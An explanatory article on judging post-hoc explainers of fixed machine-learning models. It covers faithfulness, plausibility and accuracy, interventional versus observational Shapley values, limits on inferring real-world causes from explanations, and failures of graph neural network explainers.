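# Post-hoc explainers and the fixed models they explain: how each is judged

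## What is being judged when an explanation is judged?

A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a guess about it. A bank's credit model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a probability of default; a spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". To train a model, developers give an algorithm a large set of past cases with the right answers, called labels, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. The trained model often works well, but its rule may be spread over millions of parameters, and no one can tell from looking at them why it turned down a particular applicant.

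A post-hoc explainer is a method that takes a trained model, leaves its parameters unchanged, and produces an account of what drives its outputs. A model whose parameters are held unchanged in this way is a fixed model. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, note that such a method does not affect how well the model predicts. Part of the demand for these accounts comes from the law. A US lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice giving the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe how lenders have adopted black-box models while researchers have proposed explainers to produce these notices.

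The most common kind of account is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. For the refused applicant, it might give 0.6 to existing debts, 0.3 to two missed payments and 0 to length of employment. A mask is a set of weights, usually between 0 and 1, that determines which parts of the input are kept. In the simplest version, every weight is 0 or 1. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines highlighted words as the entry-by-entry product h ⊙ x, where x is the input text and h is a mask of the same length. For example, a mask might keep only "superb" from a film review. Keeping only the few features with the highest numbers turns an attribution into a mask. A mask can also serve as a test: one can feed the remaining input back to the model and check whether the output stays the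 same.

Explanations matter most when a model has learned something it should not have, such as a spurious correlation. This is a statistical link between a feature and the label that does not come from what determines the label, and that can vanish in new data. One image classifier learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse photographs. The tag was a shortcut, a spuriously correlated feature that a model relies on.

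### Three comparisons

Suppose the horse classifier's explainer highlights the copyright tag. Is that a good explanation? It depends on what one compares with what.

Model accuracy is measured by comparing the model's predictions with the true labels, which does not involve the explanation. Faithfulness is measured by comparing the explanation with the model, to see whether the classifier really relies on the tag. The true labels aren't used here, so it makes no difference whether the picture shows a horse. The third comparison is between the explanation and either the horse itself or what a person would expect to see highlighted, and it does not involve the model. The explanation that highlights the tag is perfectly faithful but fails the third comparison completely.

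The distinction between accuracy and faithfulness is old for this field. Murdoch and colleagues call the two "predictive accuracy" and "descriptive accuracy". In their account, a model can approximate the data badly, and an interpretation method can then approximate the model badly. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), makes the same distinction. It states that "explanation accuracy is a distinct concept from decision accuracy", and that an explanation may or may not correctly describe how a system reached its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

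How much each comparison matters depends on what the explanation is for. A biologist who wants to learn about genes by studying a model of genes needs the explanation to match the model and the model to match the biology, because a faithful explanation of a bad model would not teach her about genes. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, accordingly put both kinds of accuracy in the lowest of their five tiers of evidence, as a baseline any method has to meet. Their exemplary case is the iterative random forest, a large collection of decision trees. On the task of finding enhancers (stretches of DNA that switch genes on) in fruit flies, it predicted as well as the best standard random forests, and its explanations are combinations of features taken from the trees' decision paths. An auditor who suspects a lender of discrimination needs a faithful explanation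 even if the model is bad, because the audit is meant to find out what the model does.

Comparing an explanation with the known cause is harder to arrange because somebody has to know the cause, so researchers often build data in which they know it. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a single lesion whose position was certain. The researchers checked whether two methods for drawing heat maps, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, put the hottest region on the lesion. To test faithfulness, they scrambled the detector's parameters or blanked out the region that the heat map had marked, and looked at how much the heat map and the detector's accuracy changed. Ablation CAM did better on both tests, so the experiment does not show that the two qualities can diverge,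 but it does show that testing them has different requirements. The first test needs a lesion whose position is certain, and the second needs a working model that can be altered.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a position paper on language-processing models, gives the definitions of plausibility and faithfulness that most later work cites. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations and then attached to a finished model. Its output will probably be plausible because it learns to imitate those explanations, but nothing in the training ties that output to what the model did.

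Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which they suggest may be the worst case, the judge has no reason to doubt it, whereas an implausible explanation would invite a second look.

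Their paper derives two rules for evaluating faithfulness. The first is that people should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was true to the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The second is that faithfulness should not be scored against labels supplied by people, because an explainer also has to work on the model's wrong predictions. When the model errs, the features that people would point to do not account for its answer. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, adopts a definition from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that likewise separates faithfulness from giving the correct argument for solving the task, which does not depend on how the model decides.

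An explanation that helps people isn't necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, even though every highlight would give a false account of how the model made its prediction.

A fair objection to the definition of faithfulness is that nobody has a list of the model's "true reasoning process" to check an explanation against, so every test needs a further decision about what counts as a match. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they conclude that faithfulness is one shared requirement that its definition leaves partly open. Jacovi and Goldberg raise the related concern that an explanation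 simplifies and so must go wrong somewhere, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Faithfulness remains distinct from plausibility, because the open choices all concern how to compare an explanation with the model, and none of them justifies comparing it with a person's expectations instead.

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is easy to state but hard to maintain in practice. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heat map highlighting that background is implausible because it doesn't match the tumour, but faithful because it shows what the classifier used. They say that evaluators should assess the two qualities independently, but they also propose checking faithfulness only after a method has passed on plausibility. For this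 classifier, that order would reject the explainer that exposed the flaw.

### Words with more than one meaning

"Fidelity" is a troublesome word in this literature because it is used in two senses. Lago and colleagues use it to mean faithfulness, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, finds that authors often treat "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" as interchangeable. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), however, uses it to mean how well an explanation approximates the black-box model's predictions. That sense suits explainers such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single case and offers the simple model as the explanation. The simple model can make the same predictions for different reasons, so a close approximation is not necessarily a faithful explanation.

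The meaning of "interpretability" varies even more. Lago and colleagues define it as how well someone who is not an AI expert, such as a radiologist, can understand an explanation. Papers on graph neural networks, which are models for data made of nodes and connecting edges, such as molecules, often use the word differently. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, report interpretability as an AUC score, which is calculated without testing whether a person understands the explanation. In one of their synthetic datasets, a house-shaped or ring-shaped group of nodes determines the class, and the score is the chance that a method ranks an edge from that group above an edge from elsewhere in the graph. GNNExplainer, a well-known post-hoc method, scored about 67, compared with 50 for random ranking.

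There is a smaller disagreement about what plausibility means. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word for an explanation's power to convince, whereas Lago and colleagues use it for overlap with reference annotations. The two differ whenever people are wrong about the cause.

| Term | Meaning | Other names for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | How well the model's predictions match the true labels | Predictive accuracy, decision accuracy; sometimes the "fidelity" of the model |
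| Faithfulness | How correctly an explanation reports what the model relies on | Descriptive accuracy, explanation accuracy, fidelity |
| Fidelity score | A measured stand-in for faithfulness, computed from how the output changes when one keeps or removes parts of the input | Often just "fidelity" |
| Ground-truth agreement | How well an explanation matches the features that determine the true label | "Interpretation AUC" in graph papers; "plausibility" for Lago and colleagues |
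| Plausibility | How convincing an explanation is to people, faithful or not | Persuasiveness |
| Interpretability | How well people can understand and use an explanation | Understandability; many papers measure only ground-truth agreement under this name |

### A toy case

A model with two inputs is enough to pull these quantities apart. Let every case have two features, C and S, each equal to 0 or 1, and let the label Y equal C. The feature C is hard to read, say the texture of a lesion in a scan. The feature S is easy, say a stamp that some hospitals print in the corner. Half of all cases have C = 1. In the training data S happens to equal C in 90% of cases, and training settles on the easy rule:

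f(C, S) = S

The model is right whenever S = C, so its accuracy on data like the training data is 90%. At new hospitals where the stamp has nothing to do with the lesion, S is independent of C. The chance that S = C is then one half, so accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

Two candidate explanations, "S" and "C", can be checked against the model by changing one input at a time. Flipping S always changes the output, and flipping C while holding S fixed never does. So for every possible input, "S" is faithful and "C" is unfaithful. Checking them against the cause of the label reverses the result, because C determines Y and S does not. A doctor shown both explanations would presumably find "C" more convincing. If training had produced a model that uses C instead, "C" would have been faithful and "S" unfaithful, with no change in what causes the label.

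The model's errors help distinguish the explanation "C" from the explanation "S". When C = 1 and S = 0, the right answer is 1, but the model outputs 0. Someone who believes "S" would predict this error, while someone who believes "C" would expect a 1 and could not explain the 0.

The toy case also shows how fidelity, in the sense of imitation, can mislead. The rule "answer C" imitates the model fairly well, agreeing with it on 90% of the training data, even though the model never uses C. If S had equalled C in every training case, the rule would have agreed with the model on all of that data, and we could not have learned from that agreement which feature the model uses.

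Even an official definition of "explanation" can include both candidates. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected a decision, from a justification, which is information that would be enough to choose it. Where S and C agree, S is the model's rationale and C is a good justification. The draft counts an understandable expression of either as an explanation, so an explanation that meets this definition may not be faithful to the model.

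Accuracy and faithfulness can therefore combine in all four ways. Accuracy depends on the data as well as the model. The model that reads S would be fairly accurate on its training data and useless at the new hospitals, even though neither the model nor the faithfulness of the explanation "S" had changed. The table below uses accuracy at the new hospitals.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
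|---|---|---|
| **Accurate model** | The model reads C and the explanation is "C". Example: the iterative random forest that Sanchez and Yu describe, with feature combinations taken from its own decision paths. | The model reads C and the explanation is "S". Example: a credit model that predicts default well from existing debts, with a refusal notice that blames length of employment. |
| **Inaccurate model** | The model reads S and the explanation is "S". Example: the classifier that Lago and colleagues describe, with a heat map over the background patient information it uses. | The model reads S and the explanation is "C". Example: the same classifier with a heat map over the tumour. |

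## Should an explanation be true to the model or true to the data?

In the toy case, the model's output depends only on the hospital stamp S. The lesion feature C still predicts that output well, because the two features agree in 90% of the training data. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should give C any credit. One version of Shapley values, the most popular family of feature attributions, gives C none, while another can give it two fifths of the total.

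### Two ways to leave a feature out

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. When they explain a model, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the output for one case and the average output. Suppose we learn the features of the case one at a time. Each new feature changes the output we expect, by an amount that depends on what we already knew. A feature's Shapley value φ is this change, averaged over every possible order:

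φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(K and i) − v(K)]

K is the set of features that come before i in the order. The value function v(K) is the output we expect when we know only the features in K.

The formula doesn't specify how to compute v(K). A model needs a value for every input, so an explainer has to fill in the features outside K, usually with many values drawn from data, and average the outputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of doing this. The interventional version draws the absent features without regard to the known ones, which breaks any correlation between the two groups. The observational version draws them from cases that share the known values, which keeps the correlations. Many papers call these versions "marginal" and "conditional", respectively. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the widely used explainer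 SHAP in 2017, defined it with the observational version but used the interventional one as an approximation.

A model with two inputs shows the difference. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, so the model ignores x2. The features are jointly normal with correlation 0.8, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1, compared with an average output of 0.

| Known features | v, interventional | v, observational |
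|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. There the interventional version fills in x1 from the whole population, where it averages 0, and the observational version fills it in from cases with x2 = 1, where it averages 0.8. Two features can arrive in two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes:

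Interventional: φ(1) = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1, and φ(2) = ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0

Observational: φ(1) = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6, and φ(2) = ½[(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4

The interventional credit is (1, 0) and the observational credit is (0.6, 0.4). Both add up to 1, but the observational credit assigns 40% to a feature the model does not use.

Critics of the observational version appeal to the Dummy axiom, which Sundararajan and Najmi proposed in 2019. It requires zero credit for a feature if changing its value never changes f, whatever values the other features take. The observational credit of 0.4 for x2 breaks this rule. Shapley's older rule gives zero credit to a player who never changes v. The credit for x2 doesn't break that rule, because learning x2 raises v from 0 to 0.8. The dispute is therefore over whether the rule should apply to the model's function or to what an observer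 can infer about its output.

Critics of the interventional version object that it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the example, it pairs x2 = 1 with values of x1 from the whole population, including −2, which is more than four standard deviations below the average for real cases with x2 = 1. This does no harm when f is as simple as x1, but a neural network's output on such inputs can be almost arbitrary because its training included no similar data. Many fidelity scores have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports opposite recommendations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer interventional values for almost every use because observational ones confuse association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer observational values for risk management because interventional ones rely on impossible inputs. The survey also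 describes a compromise that computes interventional values using only combinations that the data could plausibly contain.

Another drawback of observational explanations is that they describe a model together with a particular set of data. In the toy case, suppose a scan has C = 1 and S = 1, so that the output is 1 against an average of 0.5, and the stamp matches the lesion equally often in both classes. The interventional credit is 0.5 for S and 0 for C, while the observational credit is 0.3 for S and 0.2 for C. An auditor who saw the observational credit might wrongly conclude that the model partly uses the lesion. At the new hospitals, where S is independent of C, the observational credit for C drops to 0, although the model has not changed.

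Neither interventional nor observational Shapley values take account of which features cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Interventional values explain the prediction for a 13°C day the same way in winter and autumn, although 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Observational values give the season some credit, which makes sense because the season affects the temperature. But they would also credit temperature in a model that predicts hotel occupancy from the season alone, even though changing the temperature cannot change the season. The paper's causal version distinguishes the two cases, but the user has to supply the causal relations between the features.

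### Being true to the model

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change, and that depends on the lender's model. To test this case, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version of the Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the population average, one after another in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking.

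That result follows almost directly from the algebra. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is β(x − μ), its coefficient times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly this amount, so no other ranking could lower them faster. The experiment also assumes that applicants can change any feature, including age, while the others stay fixed. It therefore shows that interventional values describe the effect of changing the model's inputs, but not that real applicants would find them useful.

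The same paper gives a real example of an unused feature receiving credit. Chen and colleagues used US health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years, with a linear model that took age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional credit was zero, but its observational credit was clearly above zero because it correlates with the features the model does use. The relative importance of those features fell as a result.

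They see a use for this when a lender removes a protected attribute from a model. The model may still depend on the attribute through correlated features, and observational credit for the missing attribute would reveal the connection. They concede that an ordinary correlation analysis could reveal it too. Either method would show that the inputs carry information about the attribute, but an auditor would still need to find out which input the model uses as a substitute.

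The choice of version may matter less to people who make decisions with these explanations than the theoretical dispute suggests. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including several that fill in absent features with fixed or uniformly random values. Their 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. No version made participants' decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation, although explanations made participants more confident.

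An explainer that is meant to be true to the model should give no credit to an input the model ignores, however well that input predicts the output. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, using the term "explanatory inversion" for explanations that work backwards from the output instead of showing how the inputs led to it. In their tests on numerical data, the models predicted a quantity y from six features, of which two mattered and four were pure noise during training. In a second test set, the researchers replaced one noise feature with a multiple of y plus some noise, so that it correlated with the right answer.

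They ran similar tests on images and text. One network separated circles from squares, and they added a bright pixel to the corner of every square. A language model gave a sentence the label 1 if it contained "apple" or "banana", and they inserted an irrelevant word such as "peach" into 95% of those sentences. Their inversion score combines R, a measure of how far the explanation depends on the output, with F, a measure of faithfulness:

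inversion score = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

The table gives the scores as percentages, before and after the researchers added the correlated feature. Lower is better.

| Data and model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical, random forest | 24.0 → 38.2 | 21.8 → 39.9 |
| Numerical, support vector machine | 23.8 → 38.8 | 24.0 → 40.5 |
| Numerical, neural network | 25.7 → 42.3 | 26.8 → 43.6 |
| Images, neural network | 46.4 → 62.8 | 53.8 → 62.1 |
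| Text, neural network | 60.9 → 70.8 | 58.0 → 58.5 |

In the numerical tests, ground-truth agreement also fell for both explainers, by 3.5 to 5.3 points out of 100. The effect nearly disappeared in a control where y was the sum of two features plus noise. Every score in that control stayed below 2, with or without the correlated feature.

These results are weaker evidence of unfaithful explanations than they appear to be. Tan and colleagues define R inconsistently. In the main text it is the correlation between changes in a feature's credit and changes in the output, but in the proofs it is one minus that correlation. Under the first definition, an explainer could raise its inversion score by following the model closely. More basically, a model may still respond to the new input when its parameters are fixed. A language model that has learned to detect "apple" and "banana" might well respond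 to "peach", in which case credit for "peach" is faithful. Interventional Shapley values obey the Dummy axiom, so apart from estimation error they would give an input credit only if the model reacted to it. The tests do show that explanations shift when a correlated feature appears. Finding out whether the shift is an error would require changing that feature alone and checking whether the output changes.

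### Being true to the data

A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response has little interest in any particular model. To study this case, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew the true causes. Then they trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many of its coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by average Shapley value.

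The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the interventional ranking at every position in the list, and both beat a random order. The observational ranking did better because Lasso tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest, including some true causes. A dropped gene gets no credit from interventional values, but observational values give it a share of the credit for genes correlated with it, which puts it back on the list. Observational values also give credit to genes that cause nothing, as they did with x2 in the worked example, so their advantage depends on how many true causes the model has dropped.

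Lasso can be replaced with Elastic Net, a linear regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features instead of picking a few of them. Interventional values recovered more causal genes from Elastic Net than from Lasso, and about as many as observational values recovered from Lasso. Elastic Net took seconds to train, whereas the observational values took six hours to calculate on a laptop. The biologist can therefore get much the same benefit by training a different model and explaining it with a method that obeys the Dummy axiom. The interventional explainer's apparent weakness was largely a weakness of the Lasso model, which the explainer had described correctly.

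Many researchers treat explanations of a model as findings about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% did this, though the share in leading journals was 16.1%. A typical claim would be that customers with a high SHAP value for some feature are more likely to leave, even though the value describes only what the model predicts about them.

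To see how often such claims would be right, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, in which they knew the true effect of every feature. The datasets varied in the number of features, the strength of their correlations, and the number of squared and interaction terms. For each dataset the researchers searched many types of model and explained the best one. They then measured two things:

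- Direction alignment is the share of small changes to a feature for which the explanation and the true process agree on whether the outcome goes up or down.
- Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the order of importance in the explanation and the order in the true process.

On average both explainers did well, and SHAP did better than LIME, but both did badly on some datasets. On the worst ones, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5. LIME's direction alignment also fell to about 0.5, which is close to guessing whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome. Alignment was better for more accurate models, with SHAP's direction alignment rising by about 0.10 for each extra 5 percentage points of accuracy. But accuracy did not guarantee good alignment, because equally accurate models can rely on different features (the Rashomon effect). Among ten models of one dataset with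 accuracies within 3 percentage points of each other, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of twenty in another.

To measure strength, the researchers defined the true importance of each feature by applying SHAP to the simulated process itself. A model that copied the process perfectly would therefore score 1, apart from sampling noise. A low score mostly reflects a difference between the model and the process. An explainer can describe such a model faithfully and still rank the features wrongly for the data.

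Correlation between features was the main problem, and observational Shapley values do not solve it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It extends the result to observational Shapley values and shows that they remain unstable when the features' true effects are equal or nearly equal.

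Wang and colleagues offer a warning sign that researchers can check without knowing the truth. They train several equally accurate models and compare the explanations. Agreement between the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with strength alignment, and agreement between their LIME rankings had a correlation of 0.70. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless as a guide, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.02.

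### From a faithful explanation to a claim about the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the gap between model and world would remain even if both the model and the explainer were perfect. They call a model reliable if, roughly, it is accurate across the populations where scientists have checked it. A scientist who wants to learn about a phenomenon wants to understand its structure, by which they mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Tests of reliability and faithfulness use no information about that structure. Oh and Jin therefore conclude that no combination of the two results can establish it, and that scientists must add a premise from elsewhere, such as an independent theory or an experiment.

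They support this with three cases, in each of which the model agrees with the phenomenon more widely than in the one before.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right. The heat maps were faithful to the networks. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers correlated with the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The heat maps did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease, so the researchers had to rely on knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

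In the second case, the spurious correlation holds in every population that anyone can test. For example, suppose sick patients always take one position for the X-ray and healthy patients always take another. A model that uses position and a model that uses signs of disease would then make identical predictions on all available data, so no record of those predictions could distinguish the models. An X-ray of a sick patient in the healthy patients' position could distinguish them, but no such case occurs by chance. Someone would have to edit an image or find a ward that puts all its patients in the same position, and either step requires prior knowledge about the disease or the patients.

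For the third case, Oh and Jin suppose that the model matches the phenomenon on every input and uses no spurious feature. Two such models could still compute the same outputs by different steps, with only the first model's steps mirroring the phenomenon. Both would be perfectly reliable, and each could have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist with the first model would believe something true about the phenomenon's structure, while a scientist with the second would believe something false on equally good grounds. Oh and Jin argue that the first scientist's belief is not knowledge, because it is true only through her luck in having that model.

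Whether a scientist can use an explanation to learn about a phenomenon depends on how much they want to claim. Oh and Jin reject what they call the strong reading, that the model and its explanation together show how the phenomenon actually works. They accept the weak reading, that the two only suggest how it might work, provided the suggestion fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested. Otherwise, it might just as well describe a quirk of the training data.

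A reliabilist, who holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, could reply that a reliable model justifies beliefs whether or not it shares the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin, who attribute this view to the philosopher Juan Durán, agree about predictions. A doctor may trust an accurate forecast without knowing how the model produced it. But they point out that the model's reliability concerns outcomes, so it cannot justify a claim about mechanism. They also consider models that developers force to follow a known causal structure. A faithful explanation of such a model may well describe the phenomenon correctly, but only because the developers assumed that structure. The model can still differ from the phenomenon in how it carries out each step.

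The argument succeeds as a claim about what the two tests can guarantee. The first two cases are enough to establish it, and Wang and colleagues found similar failures in simulations with ordinary, accurate models.

The third case proves less than Oh and Jin think, because they count counterfactual organisation as part of structure. Suppose the inputs cause the outcome, and the model gives the right output even for inputs that an experimenter has deliberately changed. The model then correctly predicts what would happen if any input were different. Two models that give the same output for every input also have the same interventional Shapley values, whatever their internal steps, provided the explainer fills in absent features from the same data. Such an attribution would be true of the phenomenon as well as of the model. The scientist would still not know the mechanism between input and outcome.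 She would also need to know beforehand that the inputs are causes, since an input can predict an outcome without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm.

The argument from luck has a different weakness. It relies on the principle that grounds cannot justify a true belief if they would be equally present were the belief false. Taken literally, this would rule out most evidence. Doctors are right to take a positive test for a disease seriously, even though a healthy patient can also test positive. The argument shows that reliability and faithfulness don't prove a claim about structure, but they may still support one. How much they support it depends on how often accurate models resemble what they model, which has to be tested by experiment. The simulations suggest that they often do for the direction and relative importance of features, with some severe exceptions that a model's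 accuracy does not reveal. Oh and Jin could fairly answer that such a track record is evidence from outside the model. Either way, the practical advice matches that of Wang and colleagues, which is that researchers can use explanations to propose hypotheses about the data but need other methods to test them.

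## What can an explainer not do when the model is fixed?

An explainer cannot correct a fixed model's mistakes, because the model gives the same outputs with or without the explainer. In the toy case, the model outputs 0 for a scan with C = 1 and no stamp, no matter how good the explanation is.

Nor can an explainer faithfully report a cause that the model ignores. Many explainers choose a mask m for an input x by minimising a sum of two terms:

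loss(f(m ⊙ x)) + λ · size(m)

The loss measures how far the model's output on the masked input is from some target, and λ sets the penalty for each feature kept. If f ignores C, adding C to the mask leaves the loss unchanged but increases the penalty. The best mask therefore leaves C out, whatever the target is and however well C predicts the label. An explainer that highlighted C anyway would have failed to find the best mask or used something other than the model.

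A better algorithm can't remove that limit. But a failed search for a mask may also make an explainer miss a feature that the model does use, and a better algorithm might fix that. The true cause is missing from the explanation in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the explanation alone whether the model or the search is at fault. Research on graph neural networks has run into this problem repeatedly.

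### Searching for a subgraph

In a graph neural network, each node, such as an atom in a molecule, starts with a list of numbers describing it. In every layer, the network computes a message along each edge, combines the messages arriving at each node (by adding them, for instance), and uses the result to update that node's numbers. After three layers, a node's numbers depend on everything up to three edges away. To classify the whole graph, the network pools the numbers of all the nodes and computes class probabilities from the result.

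An explanation of such a prediction is usually a small subgraph. A graph with 30 edges has more than a billion subsets of edges, so explainers need a shortcut. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the subgraph G′ that shares the most information with the model's prediction Ŷ:

I(Ŷ, G′) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | G′)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Since the model is fixed, H(Ŷ) is constant, and the task reduces to finding a subgraph that makes the model's prediction as certain as possible. GNNExplainer gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, runs the model on the weighted graph, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the probability of the class being explained. Penalties keep the subgraph small and push the weights towards 0 or 1. GNNExplainer then discards the edges with low weights. It repeats this search for each new prediction.

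In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) train one small network, PGExplainer, to explain many graphs. For each edge, PGExplainer takes the numbers that the fixed model has computed for the two end nodes and outputs a weight. Once trained, it can explain a new graph without another search, which made it up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduces GraphMask, which also uses a shared network but decides separately for each edge in each layer whether to drop its message. It replaces each dropped message with a learned constant. GraphMask searches for the smallest set of messages that keeps the model's output within a set distance of the original.

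### One step from the trained model

Miao and colleagues describe all three methods as the second of two stages. Let G be a graph, Y its true label, f a model, and g an explainer that picks a subgraph g(G).

Stage 1: choose f to maximise I(f(G), Y)

Stage 2: keep that f, and choose g to maximise I(f(g(G)), Y), with g(G) in Ω

Here I is mutual information, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 bit when knowing one answers a yes-or-no question about the other whose two answers were equally likely. Ω is the set of subgraphs the explainer may choose from, such as those with at most ten edges.

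Miao and colleagues describe the second stage as a "single-step projection". In this picture, the space of all possible models contains a region of models that read only a permitted subgraph. Training finds a good point somewhere in the whole space. The explainer then makes a single move from that point into the region, landing where it loses the least information about the label. Because the model can't adapt to its restricted input, the explainer may be unable to reach a better point in the region. Training f and g together, as in their own method, GSAT, would allow the search to continue.

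Training a model and then explaining it can fail even when the model is perfectly accurate. Suppose two features, A and B, both always equal the label, and training produces the rule f = A AND B. The model is always right on full inputs. Suppose the explainer then keeps one feature and sets the rest to 0. The output is now always 0, whichever feature is kept, so it gives no basis for choosing A or B over pure noise, even though a model trained on A alone would always be right.

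In the caption to their picture, Miao and colleagues call post-hoc methods "always suboptimal". This is too strong, because they also allow that the result can be roughly as good as it should be if the trained model is already close to the best one for the joint task. Finding out whether trained models are usually that close requires experiments.

### Three failures in practice

Miao and colleagues tested the explainers on datasets including two standard ones, BA-2Motifs and Mutag. BA-2Motifs is the synthetic dataset of houses and rings mentioned earlier, in which each shape is attached to a random base. Mutag contains 4,337 real molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations, and the test counts the groups NO₂ and NH₂ as the true explanation. The models they explained were about 100% accurate on BA-2Motifs and about 90% accurate on Mutag.

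On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's loss stayed high throughout its search and its explanations were poor. Miao and colleagues attributed this to the mismatch in the A-and-B example. The model learned from whole graphs, so its output on a fragment may be a poor measure of how informative the fragment is.

Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of this when they compared twelve explainers in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*. They trained networks to classify graphs by whether one, two, or at least three star shapes were attached to a random base. The networks they kept for analysis were about 99% accurate. They then removed the base and gave the networks only the stars, which is what a perfect explanation was supposed to contain. Every network classified every input as having at least three stars, even when it had only one.

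An explainer can reduce the mismatch without retraining the model. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when most of those neighbours disappear, so GraphMask replaces a dropped message with a constant. GraphMask scored much better than GNNExplainer on BA-2Motifs, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

The opposite problem occurred on Mutag. PGExplainer and GraphMask picked out good explanations in the first five to ten epochs (rounds of training), while their loss was still high, but the explanations got substantially worse as the loss fell. Miao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting: the explainer finds edges that happen to separate the training molecules by label but have no real connection to the label. They suspect this is why the original papers recommend short training; Luo and colleagues stopped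 after 30 epochs. A user without the true explanations to compare against would not know when to stop training.

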